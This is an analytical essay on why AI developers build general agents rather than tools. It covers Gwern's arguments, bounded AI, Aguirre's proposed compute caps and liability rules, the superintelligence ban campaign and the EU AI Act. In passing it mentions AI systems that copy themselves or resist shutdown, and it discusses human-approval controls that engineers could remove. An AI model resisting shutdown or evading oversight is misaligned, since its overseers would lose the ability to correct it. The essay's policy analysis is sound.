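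In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected even artificial general intelligence (AGI) to run as a tool by default.

Karnofsky also answered three objections. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting some. If people want it to improve itself, they can limit it to a fixed number of rounds. And if somebody releases an agent to gain power over rivals, that person is ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy is security against reckless people. With this last answer, he concedes that some people may build agents anyway.

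A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described how programs come to act on their own even when their makers have no lust for power. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned that observation into a general argument with two premises. The economic premise is that agents are more useful because they don't have to wait for people. If a human step takes up a share h of the total time, then

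greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ h

Suppose an insurer's software spends nine minutes on a claim and a handler spends one minute approving it. The handler accounts for 10% of the time, so faster software can speed up the process at most tenfold. If the software's time falls to six seconds, the handler accounts for 91% of the total, and the insurer can save much more time only by removing the handler.

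People can also stop adding anything to a program's work. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but players later mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Developments since then mostly support the economic premise. Developers now sell general-purpose models with software that lets them act, and programmers use agents such as Claude Code to change and run programs. Allianz uses AI both to advise and to act. Its staff approve food-spoilage payouts in Australia, but it fully automates many pet insurance claims in Germany. Many customers have chosen systems that act, although Karnofsky was right that developers could separate advice from action, since the same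 model can answer questions in a chat window and act inside an agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept part of this. They expect that if a person must approve every decision, either that person will rubber-stamp them or the company will lose to a less safe competitor. But they point to other controls, such as audits, live monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They also expect businesses to reject badly controlled AI because it makes too many errors. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit.

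Waymo's cars are agents, though, so this is evidence that a market can reward well-controlled agents, but not that it will preserve tools. Crashes are also easy to blame on the company. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and competition did much less to improve safety. A wrongly refused insurance claim is probably harder to trace to a product than a crash, but easier than the harm from social media.

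### Learning by acting

Gwern's other premise is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to look at or try next learns more from each example. Suppose an insurer wants to find the price per square metre above which surveyors consider a ceiling repair inflated. To locate that price to within a thousandth of the possible range, it would need about 1,000 surveyors' verdicts on randomly chosen invoices. If it instead always asks about an invoice priced in the middle of the remaining range, each verdict halves the range, and ten are enough. The advantage is usually smaller in real problems, which are messier.

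Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

Results from reinforcement learning have since supported much of this. OpenAI's o3, for example, became much better at programming through practice. However, leading models still get much of their knowledge from predicting text that people have written. GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from past records, without being able to influence the weather itself.

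Most of the actions on Gwern's list also take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate and which examples to study. A developer can allow all of these during training and still sell a system that only gives advice. For example, AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, but the finished program proposes moves in Go.

The premise therefore supports agency in learning more strongly than agency in use, and it has little bearing on generality. An insurer could let its fraud detector choose 50 claims a month for investigation. The detector would probably learn faster from those investigations than from old files, but it would still be narrow, because someone could list both of its permitted tasks beforehand.

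### Why generality pays

If customers only wanted agents, developers could sell thousands of narrow ones. They have other reasons to make their products general.

Suppose 20 industries would each pay $30 million for AI, and one general model costs $400 million to develop and sell. Its developer makes a $200 million profit by selling to all 20. A specialist firm that serves one industry has to keep its costs below $30 million to make a profit, and it has no other customers if that industry cuts its budget. The general model's developer can add a twenty-first industry with a little extra training and a sales team.

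Aguirre argues that AI developers stand to earn the most by replacing workers. On this view, a worker won't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but a company will pay that much to replace the worker's labour. A specialist system can take over one of a claims handler's tasks, but a system that replaces the handler also has to deal with angry phone calls, letters in Welsh and claims that fit no category. The last few unusual tasks are therefore worth far more to a developer than their share of the working day suggests.

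Competition strengthens these incentives. A developer that kept to narrow products could lose customers, staff and investors to one that didn't, even if both would prefer a market without general agents. Governments also fear falling behind. Aguirre cites a US congressional commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Finally, AI that can do AI research is valuable to a developer even before it has customers, because it brings the next model sooner. Drexler argued that separate services could do this work, but research combines programming, mathematics, reading and planning, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to keep the services separate. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a 2026 article in Persuasion that campaigns for a ban, accuses the leading companies of removing people from AI development. It also quotes Sam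 Altman of OpenAI describing the company as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company".

### Whether a safer product could change the race

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz suggests that a good product could change these incentives. Companies race towards AGI partly because they consider it the best way to get the benefits of very powerful AI. If somebody showed that bounded systems could deliver most of those benefits with little loss of profit, companies might be less drawn to the race.

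Mateusz pictures every possible ability as a dimension in a space. A system becomes very useful at one level in this space, and its abilities combine into a catastrophic risk at another. Bounded AI would stay between these levels. A drug-research system, for example, would need to understand the scientific literature and design laboratory tests, but not to persuade people or copy itself to another computer. It could act on its own within the laboratory, so this proposal gives up less usefulness than Karnofsky's.

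Developers would have to limit the system's effects inside and outside its field and make sure people could interrupt it in time. The less certain they were about the limits, the more they would need a reliable way to stop it.

Mateusz doesn't claim to know whether the safe region exists or how large it is. Drug research is a favourable case, because an AI assistant for chemists has little need to be persuasive. Software engineering is much less favourable, because an agent that can find and repair security flaws also contains a lot of knowledge about how to exploit them. Many of the heaviest users of the strongest general models work in software.

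A commenter on the post also objects that convincing the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others will eventually be able to build dangerous AI. Mateusz replies that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in wide use. That seems right for customers, who may not want a general agent if a bounded one does what they need, but it is less convincing for a developer that wants to automate its own research.

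### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre doubts that such incentives will change in time and proposes that governments "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. The plan is to measure and cap computation, change who pays for harm, and regulate systems according to risk.

Under Aguirre's proposal, developers would report the computation behind any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. The caps would start at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ a second. By Aguirre's figures, the speed cap is about the speed of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Those chips would take about 116 days to reach the cap on total operations, which no developer had exceeded in training a model as of March 2025, when Aguirre was writing.

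Below the caps, the rules would depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
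| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Under Aguirre's proposal, AlphaFold would need no permission before training, because he counts it as strong only in intelligence. He would make exceptions for dangerous subjects, so a narrow system with expert knowledge of viruses would probably face stricter rules.

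The liability rules give developers a direct reason to prefer narrow products. A company that built or ran a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, so it would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. A developer could instead face ordinary liability, which usually requires proof of fault, if it showed that its system was weak, passive, demonstrably safe or narrow. A narrow system here is one designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. Models at a tenth or less of the computing caps could also qualify for ordinary liability.

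In a hypothetical example, a general agent earns $30 million a year and causes $50 million of harm, while a set of narrow products earns $20 million and causes $5 million. If victims can prove fault for only a tenth of the harm, the developer keeps $25 million from the agent and $19.5 million from the narrow products. If the developer is strictly liable for harm from the agent but not from the narrow products, it loses $20 million on the agent, and the narrow products become more profitable.

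Liability works only for harm that a company can afford to pay for. A firm with $10 billion cannot cover the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, so liability may not deter it enough. Aguirre accepts that liability can't prevent large-scale risks and would add regulation, court orders to stop dangerous work, and personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence.

### What the computing caps would miss

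Aguirre calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for ability and risk, and it is an even worse measure of generality. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, but a small chatbot that can discuss any subject can also take little computation to train. A cap would allow both systems but block an enormous weather model, even though that model is narrow. Aguirre chose computation because inspectors can count it, and meant the caps as a backstop against superintelligence rather than a test of narrowness.

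The caps would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites research that found the computation needed for image recognition of a given quality fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, developers could do with 10²⁶ operations what had taken 10²⁷ two and a half years earlier. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps, and each reduction would affect more ordinary computing.

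Enforcement depends on hardware. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments could require chips to connect only to approved partners, report their location, or stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing a licence. The United States would begin with a pause and domestic rules, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries, with an international agency to check compliance.

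Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of control impractical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep up. Restrictions would also leave fewer suppliers, so more products would share the same model and its weaknesses, which would work against a market in interchangeable components.

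Aguirre agrees that the controls will become harder to maintain, but thinks they would provide valuable time. How much time depends on how long frontier AI needs chips that only a few firms can make, and on whether China would agree to limits on its own developers.

*Keep The Future Human* acknowledges that a successful cap would delay cures for diseases, and calls this "a real cost". Aguirre argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still benefit. People who die during the wait would not benefit. His argument is strongest if tools like AlphaFold can provide most of the medical progress anyway, and weakest for discoveries that need a general system to connect distant fields.

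### A prohibition on superintelligence

The best-known call for a limit covers less than Aguirre's plan. On October 22, 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported on a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

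The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program is superhuman but would remain legal, and so would a general-purpose model that fell short of experts in several fields. The prohibition would therefore limit how capable general AI could become but give developers little reason to build narrow AI instead. Its supporters do want narrower products. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, presents AI tools as the better route to prosperity. The declaration on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and would forbid systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown.

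Politicians have begun proposing bans on superintelligence. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on September 8, 2026 that would ban it in Britain and require the country to seek an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban, accepts that an American law would fail if another country built superintelligence, and wants international agreements to prevent that. After world leaders discussed the AI race at the UN that month, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

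Countries would also have to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it. Testing finished models would be too late, so a workable ban would probably need an earlier measure. Computation is the obvious candidate, though it is a flawed measure.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is already law, and it treats general-purpose models and risky uses separately. A company that supplies a general-purpose model generally has to document it, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

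The Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, and they apply whether it contains a small specialized model or the largest general-purpose one. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not for home insurance. The supplier of a listed system has to manage its risks, check its training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and security, and show that the system complies before selling it.

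A health insurer that replaced the general model in its pricing system with a specialist model would therefore have the same duties for that use. The specialist model might be easier to test, which would make compliance cheaper, but the Act does not reward narrow ability itself.

The EU AI Act favours some narrow tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labelling a whole field such as insurance as high-risk may be a mistake, because reading a scanned form is far less dangerous than deciding a claim. The Act partly avoids this problem by exempting narrow procedural tasks, such as turning documents into structured data, provided that the system doesn't profile people. A health insurer could benefit from separating its document reader from its pricing model, since only the pricing model would have to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems.

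Aguirre objects that the EU AI Act doesn't treat AGI as an unacceptable risk. The Act also exempts military AI, and it regulates what companies offer in Europe rather than what they develop elsewhere. So an American developer could build a general agent and use it for its own research at home, as long as it never sold the agent in Europe.

### A general system made of narrow parts

Any rule that favours narrow systems gives companies a reason to combine them into a general one. Aguirre welcomes this if none of the components comes close to AGI and people can monitor how they work together. The combined system may then be highly general and capable, as long as it is also "strictly controllable".

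Strict control means that people stay central to important decisions. Where the system acts alone, someone must be able to state the probability of failure and justify that figure. Random testing would be slow, because showing that the system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs instead.

The computing cap applies to the assembled system, so a company can't avoid it by dividing a large model into pieces. Aguirre counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every network involved. Twelve specialists that each took 10²⁶ operations to train would together exceed the cap. But if a company fine-tuned twelve specialists from one base model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the base would presumably count only once, and the system would stay well below the cap.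 So the rule would favour components that share a base model, which are more likely to share its errors.

The count leaves out any computation done before a person significantly changed the input. If a claims handler rewrites the record before the letter writer receives it, the computation behind the earlier steps no longer counts. This rewards real human involvement, but it would also tempt companies to pay people to make trivial edits unless regulators defined "significant" carefully.

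Liability is harder to reconcile with the plan. Aguirre wants it to be joint and several for the most dangerous systems, so that a victim can recover the full loss from any responsible party. A firm that sold a harmless document reader for a tenth of a cent per call might have to pay for harm caused by a system that someone else assembled with it. Component makers would need either legal protection or a say in how customers used their products.

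Aguirre's allowance is consistent with the limits in principle. A composite system that is general and capable but can't act alone is strong in two of the three properties, so a company may build it with registration, audits and a safety case. However, Aguirre also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it so. If the only barrier to acting alone is an approval button that an engineer can quickly remove, the system belongs in the stricter class from the start. To qualify for the lighter rules, the company would have to make human approval difficult to remove, even for itself, and accept the delay that approval causes, which gives competitors a reason to leave approval out.
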